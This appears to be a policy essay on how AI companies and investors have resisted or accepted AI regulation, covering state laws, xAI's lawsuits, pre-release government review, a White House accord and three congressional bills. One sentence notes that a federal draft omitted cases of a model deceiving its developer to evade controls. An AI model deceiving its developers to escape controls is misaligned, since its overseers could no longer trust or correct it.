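Meta's different responses to the two California bills match its stated concern about open source, because a company that publishes its weights can still meet every requirement of SB 53. Its refusal of the EU's safety chapter doesn't fit that explanation as well, since the chapter is also compatible with open weights. Meta more likely refused it because its requirements are more detailed and give a regulator more to enforce. Andreessen Horowitz's objection is broader than Meta's, and would apply to almost any duty on a model's maker, however it releases the model.

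### The campaign against state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that senators feared the ban would break the rules for budget bills, so they rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

The administration then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House followed with a national framework for legislation in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* (2026).

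Opponents of state regulation also spent money on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up funds to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Anthropic has given money to a group that supports regulation.

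The best argument for a single national rule is that a startup serving the whole country might otherwise have to follow 50 sets of requirements, which a large company can more easily afford. But a ten-year ban on state laws, with no federal law to replace them, would have removed duties instead of unifying them.

One of the accelerationists' own arguments also weighs against the campaign. Verdon and Andreessen argue that central planners know too little and that society should let many people try many things. By that reasoning, 50 states trying different laws should learn more than Congress would by choosing one. Accelerationists can reply that a developer selling nationally can't choose among states as a customer chooses among products, so the strictest state's law may govern everyone. This reply is strong for rules on how companies build models, but weaker for rules on local uses such as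 hiring.

The federal proposals of 2026 offered national duties in exchange for limits on state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first circulated the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its limits on state laws made it harmful on balance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft didn't require actual harm for an event to count as a critical incident, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

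Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revised version, from late 2026, would not override stronger state laws.

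### xAI's free-speech lawsuits

xAI has taken its objections to court. Its first target was California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. A summary might tell an illustrator which datasets a company used and when it collected them, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains.

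xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face".

In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block enforcement of California's AI training data law while the case continues (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). On the free-speech claim, he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood, according to a summary by the news service MLex. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November.

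The appeal has divided supporters of free speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute announced a brief supporting California in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*. The institute argues that governments should have considerable freedom to require companies to disclose accurate and useful information about their products. That reasoning also fits Musk's commitment to truth, because users can better judge a supposedly truth-seeking model if they know what it was trained on. xAI's trade secrets claim better fits the company's interests, since competitors could also learn from the summaries.

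In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over SB 24-205, which requires developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The state's attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation (Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date* (2026)). xAI said the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026)). It also alleged that Colorado was improperly regulating commerce outside the state (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026)).

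The Justice Department joined xAI's side two weeks later, arguing that the law violates equal protection. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April (Privacy World's *Colorado AI Act* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* links the pause to the possibility that legislators would replace or amend the law before it took effect. The pause didn't settle whether the law violates free speech.

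xAI has a reasonable point if complying would require Grok to give false or one-sided answers about race or history. That would be the political steering Musk objects to. Its case is weaker for a system that ranks loan applicants, because a bank that turns someone down is making a decision about that person, and the law has long forbidden discrimination in lending whether or not a computer is involved.

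JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the lawsuit also makes a much broader claim, that developing an AI model is an "expressive act". If courts agree and apply the strict test xAI wants, a state could change how developers train their models only for a compelling reason and by the least restrictive means. A law requiring developers to leave dangerous virology out of training data might pass, since preventing a pandemic is a compelling reason. Broad rules on fairness or offensive content would be less likely to pass. The claim could therefore limit safeguards that Musk's argument about honesty doesn't apply to.

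### Government review before release

In June 2026 the US government began reviewing some models before release, under an order that President Trump signed on 2 June after Anthropic had shown how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The order set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models and included a clause stating that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing.

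Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after the administration agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. In a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

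Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without authority from Congress. But the administration's use of export controls gave developers good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry who had bet on Trump's hands-off approach now longed for regulation like Biden's.

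In June, the White House pressed Meta to join the review, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). By August, the framework exempted open-weight models from American companies. It applied only to closed models with leading hacking abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

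The exemption gives Zuckerberg what he wants, American open models without a government delay, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds. For open weights, a review before release is the government's last chance to prevent harm, whereas it can still act after a hosted model is released. Supporters can answer that open models lag behind the best closed ones and that delays would help Chinese competitors. The first point justifies a lighter review for models that are well behind, but not an advance exemption for every open model, because a developer may not know how capable its model is until someone has tested it.

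The government has also kept the framework secret. Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) writes in Lawfare that outsiders still don't know which models it covers or who may see it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

People who fear concentrated power or censorship should worry about secrecy more than most supporters of regulation do. Conner suggests in a think-tank article that a government could give one political party early access to a model, favour a company the president's family had invested in, or quietly demand changes to a model's answers. He proposes disclosure, access to courts and possible votes by Congress to overturn a decision.

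A precedent for licensing with free-speech protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court decision. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should have free-speech protections anyway. Such protections would answer much of the censorship objection to licensing, but not the accelerationists' objection to delay.

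### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Musk and Zuckerberg signed a voluntary accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to trust that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

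The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed to these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
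| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Hiring an auditor is a small step if the auditor can't test the most dangerous version of a model or reports only after the company has published the weights.

### Three bills and Chinese open models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

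| Bill | Who tests models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A supporter of open weights could comply with any of these as long as the regulator decides before publication and doesn't demand control of downloaded copies. MONITOR would conflict with Zuckerberg's opposition to fixed waiting periods if approval took a long time. Effective accelerationists would have to reject only the SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities, which is meant to slow that growth. Musk called for pacing in September, so he has less reason to object to that power.

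The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for unintended actions their models take against third parties, whom Andreessen's market argument and Mensch's "second order pressure" do little to protect. With open weights, the difficult cases will involve people who have altered a model, and SB 1047 shows how important it is to decide who is responsible for those changes.

Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones in hacking skills, then by the time those measures start, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as the best closed model was a year after the law passed.

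Lawmakers are also considering who may use open models. In a report covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees said they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. Zuckerberg shares the second aim but opposes restrictions on foreign open models. A purchasing ban would be easier to enforce than a general ban on downloads, because the government can check its contractors, but it would not stop an attacker from using the same weights.

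### Which kinds of duty they resisted

| Type of duty | Who accepted it | Who fought or refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices | Meta and xAI (SB 53) | Andreessen Horowitz (SB 53) |
| Publishing training-data summaries | No clear case | xAI (AB 2013) |
| Testing and outside review | Mistral and xAI (EU safety chapter); Meta and xAI (White House accord) | Meta (EU safety chapter) |
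| Shutdown and liability after release | Musk (SB 1047) | Meta and Andreessen Horowitz (SB 1047) |
| Approval before release | No clear case | Zuckerberg, if it means a fixed delay |
| Limits on what a model produces | xAI, for weapons (EU safety chapter) | xAI, for discrimination (Colorado) |

Disclosure of safety practices has drawn the least resistance, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks. Disclosure of training data has drawn more. xAI rejected both the EU's copyright chapter and the training-data summaries required by California's AB 2013, and Zuckerberg wants looser rules on training data. Copyright lawsuits are a more likely reason for this resistance than concerns about censorship or openness, because a public summary could help authors and artists show that a company used their work. The definition of open-source AI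 even requires developers to describe their data, so a committed advocate of open source should welcome a law like AB 2013.

Meta's position on testing depends heavily on who enforces the duty. It accepted an outside auditor under an American accord with no penalties, but refused a European chapter that also provides for outside evaluation. A company could reasonably trust one government more than another, or prefer to try audits before they become law. The accord says it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress does so and Meta objects, Meta will be objecting to being legally bound, since it has already agreed to the audits.
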